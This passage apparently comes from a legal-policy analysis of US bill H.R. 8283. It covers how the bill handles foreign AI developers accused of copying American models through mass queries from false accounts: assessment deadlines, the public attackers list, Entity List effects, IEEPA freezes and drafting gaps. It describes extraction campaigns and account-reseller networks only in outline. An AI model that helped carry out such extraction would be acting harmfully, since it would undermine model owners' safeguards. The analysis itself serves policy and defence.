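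However, IAPS points out that antitrust and privacy law may discourage companies from sharing information with each other, and that the bill doesn't address either. The bill also doesn't expressly allow Commerce to pass what it receives to other agencies, some of which may have intelligence that could confirm or contradict a company's account.

The bill requires Commerce to examine "the strengths and weaknesses of various detection approaches". But Commerce must also identify the first attackers in the same assessment, which is due within 180 days. Officials could therefore identify attackers before they have worked out which detection methods to trust.

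The bill also sets no standard of proof, such as "more likely than not" or the stricter "clear and convincing evidence," for Commerce to find that a company carried out an attack. In the example of the 10 million accounts, a flag from the detector would fail even the looser standard, because 91% of flags would be wrong. The bill's definition of an attack wouldn't stop an official from relying on a flag. Congress could require at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as a pattern of requests and proof of a false identity, before Commerce names anyone.

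## Who would be investigated and publicly named, and when?

The Commerce Department would investigate foreign AI developers suspected of extraction attacks and foreign sellers of accounts. It would have 180 days to finish the first round of investigations. The public list would be narrower, clearly covering only attackers, and only for attacks in the past year. A company named by mistake would have no set procedure for contesting the listing.

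The bill leaves the choice of names to Commerce. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* cited Bloomberg's view that possible targets included DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, along with larger companies. In a September advisory, the security agencies accused those three and three others, so Commerce would start with at least six candidates.

### The calendar

Suppose the bill became law on January 1, 2027, two days before this Congress ends. The deadlines would fall as follows.

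| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2027 | First assessment of attackers and account sellers |
| July 30, 2027 | Report to Congress, public guidance on defenses, and the vote on the Entity List |
| About July 30 in 2028, 2029 and 2030 | Updated reports to Congress with any additional names |
| No date set | The public list and the confidential channel for companies |

The report would go to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

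After the first assessment, Commerce would have to keep looking "routinely" for new attacks and account sellers, with no fixed interval. The three annual updates would cover additional parties identified under the subsection on the first assessment, but Commerce would find new attackers under a different subsection. This is a small drafting problem, since Congress presumably wants the updates to cover those attackers too.

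### What the first assessment must cover

The text that the U.S. House of Representatives published in April lists eight matters:

1. Which entities of concern have carried out extraction attacks, now or in the past, and which are fraudulent account network providers.
2. Which countries the attacks came from, and where the account providers are.
3. Which government bodies in countries of concern have given those parties material assistance.
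4. How the attackers operate, including the part account providers play, where those providers have offices and data centers, and how many attacks were attempted in the previous two calendar years.
5. The strengths and weaknesses of different ways to detect an attack.
6. The economic and national security consequences of successful attacks in the same two years.
7. What the US government is doing to help model owners detect and deter attacks, and to punish the attackers.
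8. A diplomatic strategy for getting allies to help detect and prevent attacks.

Only the first of these determines who could face penalties. It has no cutoff date, so Commerce could count the campaigns that DeepSeek allegedly began in late 2024. The two-year limit applies to the number of attacks and their consequences. If Commerce began work in January 2027, the two-year period would cover 2025 and 2026.

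The third matter could lead to a new and much more serious accusation, that a Chinese ministry had supplied money or chips to a laboratory that copied American models. The September advisory said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying.

The assessment may not show how much each Chinese laboratory's development depends on distillation, the largest gap in the public evidence, although Just Security expects it to. The bill calls for the consequences of successful attacks in general, not an estimate for each company, and Commerce would have the same trouble as everyone else finding out what happens inside a Chinese laboratory.

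The diplomatic strategy would also have earlier efforts to build on. On April 24, two days after the committee approved the bill, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

### Which agencies would take part

Under the amended bill, Commerce would lead "in coordination with" every agency on the Operating Committee for Export Policy. President Clinton's executive order *Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995) established that committee. Its voting members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA send nonvoting representatives. The order also lists an arms control agency that has since become part of the State Department.

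The committee normally settles disputes over export licenses. If Defense wants to refuse a sale that Commerce would allow, the committee's chair, whom Commerce appoints, hears both sides and decides. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)*, the decision takes 14 days on average, and an agency that disagrees has five days to appeal to a higher committee. *Behind The Curtain At Commerce’s Operating Committee*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, describes the Operating Committee as an obscure body that can determine whether a deal worth billions of dollars succeeds.

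The bill uses the committee's membership but not its procedure, so if Defense wanted to name a company and Commerce did not, there would be no vote or appeal. The U.S. Code section that the bill cites to identify the committee allows majority votes only in license disputes over a few technologies, such as parts for jet engines. Commerce would therefore probably have the final say over who counts as an attacker.

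This group leaves out the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, and CISA, which is part of Homeland Security. Both were behind the September advisory, along with the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department. Commerce can still ask the FBI and CISA for evidence, and it would be odd not to, but the bill doesn't require it.

### What companies would report and receive

During the assessment, Commerce would have to consult American companies whose models had been attacked, as well as other companies, academics and industry groups, to learn how attackers behave and work out good defenses. The attacked companies could refuse to take part. The bill doesn't mention consulting the accused, but its list of those to consult includes "other appropriate entities", which is broad enough to let Commerce ask the accused for their side.

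Commerce would also have to set up a permanent channel through which model owners could report attacks and account sellers "voluntarily, quickly, and confidentially". The bill describes only reports from companies to the government. CBO read it as also requiring Commerce to share threat information with model owners, but no provision plainly requires this. Just Security presumes that information would flow both ways in practice. In its April memo, the White House already promised to tell American AI companies who is attempting large-scale distillation and how.

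Whether Commerce passes information back to AI companies matters because attackers move between models. Suppose OpenAI discovers that 3,000 false accounts were paid for through the same small processor in Hong Kong. Anthropic would want to know quickly, before the same people open accounts with Claude. Under the bill, OpenAI could tell Commerce, but Commerce would have no duty to tell Anthropic.

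OpenAI could also warn Anthropic directly, if its lawyers did not object on antitrust grounds. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what companies shared about distillation, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar worry about cybersecurity by announcing that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing. Congress put that position into law the next year. Just Security recommends the same two steps for distillation and suggests adding the legal protection to H.R. 8283. That would be useful because a warning passed through a government office may arrive too late to stop the copying.

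The public guidance, due on July 30 in the example, would set out best practices for detecting, preventing and responding to attacks. It would probably help smaller model owners most, because the largest ones already have teams working on the problem. Because attackers could read the guidance too, it would have to leave out some details. Commerce could safely advise companies to check for many accounts that share a payment card, but it would be unwise to publish how many such accounts trigger a particular company's alert.

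The October bill on NIST guidance would also bring companies together to discuss defensive cybersecurity (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). If both bills passed, Commerce, which includes NIST, could probably meet both guidance requirements with one document.

### Who would go on the public list

The AI Model Extraction Attackers List would include "information about specific individuals and entities of concern" that Commerce had found to have "conducted or directed" attacks in the past year, so Commerce could name people as well as companies. Anthropic said it had traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, so an engineer following a manager's instructions might appear by name on an American government website.

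The public list may not cover sellers that only supply accounts, because they neither conduct an attack nor direct one. Commerce must still look for them in every assessment, and the report to Congress would identify them. A seller that also collected the answers for a laboratory would be easier to list. The gap looks like an oversight, because a public warning about account sellers would be more useful than one about DeepSeek. American AI companies already know to watch for DeepSeek, but a payment processor or phone company may not know that one of its customers is opening thousands of false accounts.

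The one-year limit could also exclude some of the best-documented cases. If Commerce finished its assessment on June 30, 2027 and counted back from that day, the Xiaomi traffic from March and April 2026 that Anthropic described would be too old, as would most of Alibaba's traffic from May to July. DeepSeek's two weeks of traffic in July would still count. If Commerce instead counted back from the list's publication on, say, September 1, 2027, every exchange that Anthropic counted in its September 2026 report would be too old. A company could still be listed for later attacks, but one that had stopped copying would appear only in the report to Congress.

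That may be a sensible result, since it gives companies a reason to stop. But the bill is unclear about how long a name stays on the list. It says Commerce must publish the list on its website "for up to 5 years". This could mean that a name comes off after a year without a new attack, or that it stays for as long as the list is online. The bill also sets no minimum period, so Commerce could take the whole list down after a month.

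Huizenga's June version, which the U.S. House of Representatives posted, has the same gaps. Both versions protect the American companies that supply the evidence by barring Commerce from publishing a model owner's confidential information in the list or the guidance without the owner's express permission. The section on the report to Congress has no such rule.

### What a named company could do about a mistake

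The Commerce Department could mistake an ordinary customer for an attacker. Suppose a company in Shenzhen makes customer-service software and is also training a small model of its own. It buys access to Claude through a reseller and uses it only to answer customers' emails, but the reseller mixes the company's requests with those of an AI laboratory. Commerce would see a large number of requests, false accounts and a new model under development, and might list the company as an attacker.

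The company got around Anthropic's location rules, but it did not use Claude to build a model, so it did not carry out an extraction attack. Under the bill, Commerce would not have to warn the company before naming it, publish any evidence, or consider a request to remove its name. The listing itself would carry no penalty, but a foreign bank or customer might drop the company because of it. Commerce could correct the mistake if it chose to. By contrast, even when only a single export license is in dispute, the Bureau of Industry and Security lets the applicant give information to the Operating Committee's chair in person.

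Maldonado wants Congress to amend the bill to require a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list, while still protecting classified sources and methods. Without one, Maldonado argues, the list could harm organizations that did nothing wrong and invite legal challenges abroad. The bill would already allow a summary, because it doesn't limit what "information" the list may show, but it wouldn't require one.

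The main objection to publishing a summary is that it could reveal company secrets and show attackers how they were caught. If Commerce explained that it had linked 500 accounts through one type of device, the next attacker would vary its devices. Much of the evidence would also come from American AI companies, which could refuse to let Commerce publish their confidential information. Just Security notes that the government often bases Entity List and IEEPA decisions on undisclosed records, including classified ones, and that these decisions tend to survive legal challenges.

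This is a good reason to leave out some details, but not everything. Anthropic has already published the dates, volumes and aims of several campaigns, along with sample prompts, and evidently thought it could do so without ruining its defenses. If the government published a similarly detailed summary, the Shenzhen company would know which weeks and which model were at issue, and could then produce its own records for those weeks.

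The US Trade Representative already publishes a roughly similar list. Its annual Notorious Markets List names online and physical markets that allegedly sell pirated or counterfeit goods and, like the list in H.R. 8283, imposes no penalty. Before each edition, the office invites public submissions and then rebuttals, and the published list includes a short explanation for each market. The office listed Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in 2011, removed it in 2012 and listed it again in 2016. The comparison isn't exact, because any shopper can find counterfeit handbags on a website, but only a model's owner can see who queried its servers. Commerce could address this difference by sending its allegations privately to the accused company and allowing 30 days for a reply before publishing.

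Without such a procedure, a named company would have to go to court. That worked for Xiaomi in 2021, after the Defense Department put it on a list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The department had relied partly on an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. A federal judge found the evidence too weak and suspended the restrictions, and the department later took Xiaomi off the list.

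But that listing barred Americans from investing in Xiaomi, so the company could point to a legal consequence. Courts usually won't review an agency's decision unless it has legal consequences, and damage to reputation alone is generally not enough for a constitutional claim. A company on the Attackers List could argue that Commerce's finding also exposes it to a freeze on its property. A judge might accept that, or might rule that the company can't sue unless the President freezes its property.

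## What would being put on the Entity List do to an AI developer?

A listing would make it much harder for a foreign AI developer to buy American hardware and commercial software, but probably wouldn't stop it from querying an American model. The Chinese developer Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025 and still releases some of the world's strongest open-weight models. H.R. 8283 would require officials to vote on listing new attackers. Because of a drafting gap, that vote would not cover any of the campaigns American companies have reported so far.

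### Who decides, and on what grounds

The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements* covers companies that act against US national security or foreign policy interests, or are at significant risk of doing so. The 2025 Federal Register notice that listed Zhipu gives the standard of evidence as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts".

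That is a fairly low standard, but the bill sets none at all for its own public list. A detector's flag on a few accounts would be a weak basis for a listing, but payment records tying hundreds of false accounts to a developer's staff would probably be enough. The EAR do not need to mention distillation, because the phrase "contrary to the national security or foreign policy interests" is broad, and the bill's opening section says that extraction attacks threaten both.

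The End-User Review Committee decides whether to list a company. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a company by majority vote but removes one, or changes its entry, only by unanimous vote. With four departments voting, a listing would presumably need three votes, and any one department could then block the company's removal.

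Commerce can list a company without advance notice or public comment. The company can then write to the committee's chair to ask for removal and give its reasons, according to BIS. A developer on the bill's public list would have no such procedure.

At the April markup, the House Foreign Affairs Committee also voted 44–0 to approve H.R. 8169, which would speed up decisions on adding companies to the Entity List and removing them. H.R. 8283 would set a deadline for one decision and would not change the rest of the process.

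### What the developer could no longer buy

A hypothetical developer in Wuhan trains its models on Nvidia and Huawei chips, runs its business on American software, and has distilled Claude through false accounts. If the committee voted to list this developer, it would also have to choose the terms, because the bill doesn't specify which items should need a license or how officials should review applications.

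The terms would probably resemble Zhipu's. Sellers need a license to supply Zhipu with "all items subject to the EAR", and officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning they normally refuse them. Under those terms, the Wuhan developer's position would change as follows.

| What the developer wants | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 chips | License needed, decided case by case | License needed, normally refused |
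| Ordinary American servers and laptops | Usually no license needed | License needed, normally refused |
| Paid American software to install | Usually no license needed | License needed, normally refused |
| Free public software and open-weight models | No license needed | No license needed |
| American software used online | Usually no license needed | Usually no license needed |
| Claude, through its API | Barred by Anthropic's own rules | Barred by Anthropic's own rules |

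Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is in another country, as Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) explains. Listing would therefore not create that requirement. But in January 2026, BIS moved license applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, Mayer Brown (2026) reported. A listing on Zhipu's terms would end the Wuhan developer's chance of getting those chips, so it would do more harm than a similar listing would have done in 2025.

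The ban on ordinary goods would be more of an inconvenience than a serious threat, because a Chinese developer can buy laptops and servers from Chinese makers. It might have trouble replacing American equipment that its systems already depend on. Resellers abroad would also be covered, so a distributor in Malaysia would need a US license to sell American equipment to the developer. When Commerce listed Zhipu, it gave goods already in transit under existing orders about a month to arrive.

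A foreign-made product can also be "subject to the EAR" if it contains enough controlled American parts or is the direct product of certain American technology or software. This is how US rules apply to Nvidia chips made in a Taiwanese factory. For some listed companies, including Huawei, Commerce adds a footnote to the entry that extends the license requirement to more foreign-made products. Zhipu's entries cite only the general rule, § 744.11, so a foreign supplier has more freedom to sell to Zhipu than to Huawei. The bill would also leave it to the committee to decide whether to add such a footnote.

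Whether the listing restricts software depends on how the developer gets it. A program that an American company sends to Wuhan for installation is an export. Software that anyone can download is generally outside the export regulations, so the developer could keep using public programming tools and even build a new model from an American open-weight one.

BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code. An American company could therefore let the Wuhan developer use its online accounting program, although its lawyers might advise against serving a listed customer. Renting computing power is now more restricted, because a November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, listed or not (Morrison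 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

### Does a query count as an export?

Being on the Entity List would probably not stop the Wuhan developer from using Claude. When the developer sends a question, Anthropic runs the model on its own servers and returns text. The developer never receives the weights, design or source code. Under BIS's traditional view of cloud software, Anthropic is providing a service rather than exporting its model, so the listing would not prohibit it from answering.

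Commerce briefly took the opposite position in June 2026. Its June 12 letter to Anthropic required a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use the Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. The letter treated API access as a "release" of the model, which was new, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

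Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular transaction. Such letters usually restrict sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating a prompt and reply as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". It cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

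Commerce's best reply would be that distillation changes this, since a user who collects enough answers can reproduce some of the model's abilities. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Someone with the object code can work backwards toward the source code, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

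The comparison is less helpful for a user in Wuhan, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. But Anthropic doesn't send the model abroad in any form, so the essay's conclusion holds.

The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that a single reply might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a regulated item. This could matter for a listed company, because exporters need a license to send it any technology subject to the regulations. If Claude wrote the Wuhan developer a detailed, unpublished process for making a chip component, that reply might count as an export by Anthropic. It would be much harder to say the same of a worked solution to a school math problem, and Anthropic could not easily sort millions of replies into the two groups.

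Commerce dropped its license requirement for both models on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had already sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal makes a court less likely to settle the question. Congress could settle it by passing the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown's lawyers take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now.

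Putting the Wuhan developer on the Entity List would punish it for querying Claude, but would not make further queries an export violation. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese companies, but an American developer with looser rules could probably keep serving a company on the list. Blocking sanctions, by contrast, would forbid Americans to deal with the Wuhan developer at all.

### The 30-day window in section 5(a)

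Section 5(a) of the bill requires the committee to vote on whether to add certain companies to the Entity List, though the committee may reject them all.

The section also limits which companies the committee must consider. In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives published in April, these are companies that conducted attacks, or facilitated them through account networks, "after the date of the completion of the assessment". But the vote is due by day 210, only 30 days after Commerce's deadline for finishing the assessment.

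If the bill became law on January 1, 2027 and Commerce took all the time it was allowed, only attacks in the 30-day window between June 30 and July 30 would count. If Commerce finished early, on April 11, the window would grow to 110 days.

Even with a longer window, Commerce might not identify any new attackers by July 30, which would leave the committee with nobody to vote on. Officials would first need to learn of a new campaign, link its accounts to a company and prepare a case. Anthropic's September 2026 report mostly covered traffic from May to July, which suggests that even a company with direct access to the records may need weeks or months to publish its findings.

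The bill doesn't clearly require another vote after that. Commerce would keep looking for attacks "routinely", and the committee could vote on what Commerce found, but section 5(a) sets only one deadline, so the committee might never have to vote on a company caught in October 2027.

The phrase "after the date of the completion" is much more naturally read as describing when an attack happened than when officials identified it. Section 5(a) refers to companies identified through the routine assessments, and the section on those assessments covers attacks "that occur after" the first assessment is complete. Reading the phrase as the date of identification would bring in old campaigns that came to light later.

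The bill would not require a vote on adding Alibaba or DeepSeek to the Entity List for their alleged past campaigns. The President could still freeze their property, a harsher penalty than listing, because section 5(b) covers companies identified in either the first assessment or the later ones.

Limiting the vote to 30 days of new conduct seems more likely to be a drafting mistake than an attempt by Congress to give companies a chance to stop before it punishes them, since it would be an odd way to do that. The committee could still list the accused companies for past activities, because its existing rules allow this and nothing in the bill takes that power away.

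The gap remains in the later House texts. The amendment the House committee adopted in April changed only which department does what, and section 5005(a) of Huizenga's June version repeats the timing. IAPS suggested several technical corrections to the bill, including one to this subsection, but did not mention the gap. Congress could close it by referring to both assessments, as section 5(b) already does, and by requiring a new vote after each annual update.

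### Subsidiaries and other affiliates

A listed developer could try to buy through a related company. Section 5(a) is meant to prevent this by requiring the committee to also consider "any affiliate", based on "ownership of 50 percent or more in the aggregate, directly or indirectly". An affiliate wouldn't need to have taken part in an attack. If the Wuhan developer owned 60% of a Singapore company that rented servers for it, the committee would have to consider both companies.

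The wording clearly covers a subsidiary that the attacker owns, but it might also cover a parent that owns at least half of the attacker, because it doesn't specify which company must own the other. If a large technology group had a small AI laboratory, the committee might have to vote on the whole group over the laboratory's conduct.

Commerce wrote a similar rule in September 2025, usually called the Affiliates Rule. It automatically extends Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. Officials add the stakes together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30% by one listed developer and 25% by another. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If the Wuhan developer owned 60% of the Singapore company, and the Singapore company owned half of a Thai one, the rule would restrict sales to all three.

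The rule is not in force, however. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the US-China trade truce.

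Until the rule returns, the restrictions cover only the companies named on the list, including their branches and other parts that aren't legally separate (Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025)). The Singapore subsidiary could therefore buy ordinary American equipment for its own use unless the committee listed it by name. It couldn't lawfully pass the equipment to its parent without a license. It would still need a license for advanced chips because its ultimate parent is Chinese.

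The bill would leave the Affiliates Rule in place. The committee would decide which affiliates to name, while Commerce's rule would cover majority-owned affiliates automatically. If the rule's suspension ends on schedule, a July 2027 vote to list the Wuhan developer would restrict its majority-owned foreign subsidiaries whether or not the committee named them. If another trade deal extends the suspension, the committee's choice of names would matter much more, and a listed developer could set up a new subsidiary after the vote that would not be automatically restricted.

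### What happened to Zhipu

Zhipu's case is the best available evidence of how listing affects an AI developer. Commerce added ten companies in Zhipu's group to the Entity List on January 16, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. In its notice, Commerce said they advanced China's military modernization "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research" and did not mention distillation.

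Zhipu AI, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University, was backed by Alibaba and Tencent and valued at nearly $3 billion, according to TechCentral. It said the decision to blacklist it lacked a factual basis and would not significantly affect its business, because it had "all the core tech it needs" (Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*).

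Zhipu had reason to say that whether or not it was true, but its later models support the claim. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 led the rankings of open-weight models in mid-2026. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it scored 81, compared with 85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 84 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 74 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to make generally available five months earlier. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China noted that NIST had called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet.

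Zhipu says it trained the GLM-5 family on about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and no Nvidia chips, which Tom's Hardware treats as evidence that the export controls have failed. The general controls on China already restricted Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 when Commerce listed Zhipu, so Zhipu would have lost most of its access to them anyway, although Tom's Hardware attributes the loss to the listing. The listing added the ban on ordinary American goods and, from January 2026, excluded Zhipu from the easier review of H200 applications.

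The listing may also have pushed Zhipu toward Chinese suppliers sooner than its rivals. Invezz's *China's Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026) reported that Zhipu sped up its work with domestic chipmakers, including Cambricon, after the listing. In January 2026, Zhipu announced an image model trained entirely on Huawei chips. No other major Chinese AI firm had advertised a similar success at the time.

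That change must have made Zhipu's work harder. Even Huawei's newer Ascend 910C runs models at only about 60% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, so Zhipu needs more chips for the same work. Its engineers also had to adapt their software to a different system. Zhipu might have built better models, or built them sooner, with free access to American hardware, but outsiders can't tell how large the difference is.

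The commercial damage is also hard to measure. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would hurt business confidence in Zhipu and hinder its cooperation with foreign partners. This is plausible because a foreign bank may not want a listed supplier even when the law allows it. But anyone can download an open-weight model without signing a contract with its maker, so Zhipu's technology can still reach users who would hesitate to become its customers.

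The traffic that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu in June and July 2026 came about a year and a half after the listing. If Anthropic is right, Zhipu lost legal access to American equipment but kept illicit access to American models, which H.R. 8283 is meant to stop. Zhipu's success therefore shows that a listed company can stay competitive, but not that it can do so without American help.

### Has Commerce listed anyone for distillation?

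As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have put any developer on the Entity List for distillation. Zhipu is on the list, but for its alleged military role. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, despite two months of speculation that it would. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 and the government to list the Chinese labs involved.

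Neither the White House's accusation against Moonshot nor the security agencies' September advisory obliged the End-User Review Committee to hold a vote.

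## What would freezing a company's property add?

A freeze would bar Americans from almost all dealings with a foreign AI developer, including paying it, investing in it and letting it query their AI models. The Entity List, by contrast, mainly restricts what a developer can buy. H.R. 8283 would let the President freeze an attacker's property but would not require it, and the President would probably have to declare a national emergency first. It is legally unsettled whether American companies could keep running a frozen developer's open-weight models.

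### How a freeze works

Under IEEPA, the President must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President must then declare a national emergency over that threat, notify Congress immediately and publish the declaration in the Federal Register. The President must also send Congress a report explaining the threat and the planned response, followed by further reports at least every six months. The emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it.

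These conditions are not hard to meet. The Congressional Research Service report *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) lists 69 IEEPA emergencies up to January 2024, 39 of them still in force. The emergencies had lasted nearly nine years on average, and none had ended without the President's agreement.

The President next issues an executive order, often the same document that declares the emergency. The order describes the conduct that can lead to a freeze and may name the first targets. The Treasury usually adds others later. President Clinton's 1995 order against Colombian drug traffickers, for example, named some people and let the Treasury add anyone who gave them material, financial or technological support. H.R. 8283 is narrower because it covers only parties the government has identified through the bill's assessments.

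The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the names of blocked companies, and Americans must comply at once. A bank that holds a named company's money must put it in a blocked account and report it to OFAC. Other Americans must stop doing business with the company unless OFAC gives them a license. The company still owns its money but cannot use it. Under IEEPA, the government may confiscate foreign property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack on the United States.

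A freeze can hurt even a developer that keeps no property in the United States. Suppose a Brazilian customer owes the Wuhan developer $50,000. If the customer pays in dollars, the money will probably pass through an American bank, which must freeze it. The developer could ask for yuan instead, and the bill doesn't authorize penalties on a foreign bank merely for handling that payment.

OFAC also treats a company as blocked if blocked parties own at least half of it, even if OFAC hasn't named it. The Wuhan developer's Singapore subsidiary would therefore lose its American business on the same day as its parent. Commerce has suspended its similar rule for the Entity List, so a freeze would currently be harder to escape through a subsidiary than an Entity List listing. OFAC's rule doesn't extend to a blocked company's owners, so freezing a small laboratory's property would not freeze that of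 the technology group that owns it.

| Dealing with the Wuhan developer | On the Entity List | Under a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Selling it an American server | Needs a Commerce license | Needs a Treasury license |
| Processing its dollar payments | Generally lawful | Bank must freeze the money |
| Buying its shares | Generally lawful | Unlawful without a license |
| Paying for its API | Generally lawful | Unlawful without a license |
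| Answering its prompts to an American model | Usually lawful | Unlawful without a license |
| Running its open-weight model on one's own machines | Lawful | Unsettled |

### What section 5(b) allows

Under section 5(b), the President "may" block the property of identified attackers and account sellers. The bill sets no deadline and requires no vote, so Commerce could identify six Chinese developers and the President could block none of their property. Just Security calls this discretion useful because the President could delay a freeze while bargaining with a company, or decide against it if the company stopped copying. The BLADE Act's mandatory penalties would leave less room for bargaining.

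A freeze is a realistic possibility. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese developers without waiting for Congress, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

The power to freeze property covers past campaigns as well as new ones, unlike the required vote on the Entity List. But it applies only to "entities of concern". The Vietnamese account seller in the earlier example, which nobody in China owns or directs, might face a vote but not a freeze. The definition includes individuals, so the President could block the American brokerage account of an engineer in Beijing whom Commerce had identified as an attacker.

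### Would the President need to declare an emergency?

The President would probably have to declare a national emergency before freezing a company's property under H.R. 8283, unless an existing emergency already covered the threat. The bill's April text lets the President act "pursuant to" IEEPA, which requires an emergency. Congress sometimes waives that requirement in sanctions laws by stating that "the requirements of section 202 of such Act" do not apply. Neither the April text nor Huizenga's June version, both published by the House, has such a clause.

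The Venezuela sanctions are a useful precedent. In December 2014, Congress passed a law directing the President to freeze certain officials' property. According to Casey and colleagues, the law used standard wording with no waiver. The following March, President Obama declared a national emergency in the order that froze the first officials' property.

Government lawyers would have little reason to freeze a company's property without the President first declaring a national emergency. A declaration is easy to make, and leaving it out would give the company a good argument in court. A President who wanted to avoid one could argue that section 5(b) would be pointless if it only repeated a power that IEEPA already grants. The bill's opening section also describes extraction attacks as a threat to national security and foreign policy, which is close to the finding that IEEPA requires. But that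 section only expresses the "sense of Congress" and has no legal force, and Congress evidently knows how to waive the declaration requirement when it wants to.

The President might instead rely on an existing emergency, such as the one President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. That would work only if copying a model through false accounts fits the threat described in that declaration. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the usual waiver to section 5(b).

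The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling on tariffs, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, does not weaken the power to freeze property. The justices held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, partly because tariffs raise revenue and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. They cited "prohibiting transactions" as an example of what IEEPA does authorize, and a freeze does that without raising revenue.

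### The exceptions

Section 5(b) has three exceptions:

- Sanctions would not apply to admitting a foreigner whom the United States must let in under its agreement with the United Nations, which has its headquarters in New York, or under other international obligations.
- They would not apply to sales of food, farm products, medicine or medical devices, or to humanitarian aid and the payments and transport it requires.
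- They would not apply to authorized American intelligence, law enforcement or national security activities.

The UN exception has no effect in this bill. It concerns the entry of foreigners, but section 5(b) only authorizes the President to block property. The drafters probably copied the exception from a sanctions bill that included a visa ban. Because this bill has no such ban, an executive at a blocked developer could still apply for an American visa. The President could use immigration law to keep that person out, as Obama did with the Venezuelan officials in the same order that froze their property.

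The humanitarian exception would matter little to a company that only makes AI models, but it would matter more to Alibaba, whose shopping sites sell food and medicine. An American fruit grower could apparently keep selling cherries through those sites during a freeze, while an American clothing company would have to stop.

The third exception would let an intelligence agency keep buying access to a blocked developer's models to study them. It presumably would not protect an American security company that did the same research on its own initiative.

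The bill has no exception for imported goods. In October 2026, the US government froze the property of a Beijing venture fund under a separate law on trade-secret theft, but still allowed Americans to import goods from it (Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026)). Under H.R. 8283, a freeze on Xiaomi would also block imports of its phones and appliances, unless the Treasury licensed them.

### Who would pay the penalties

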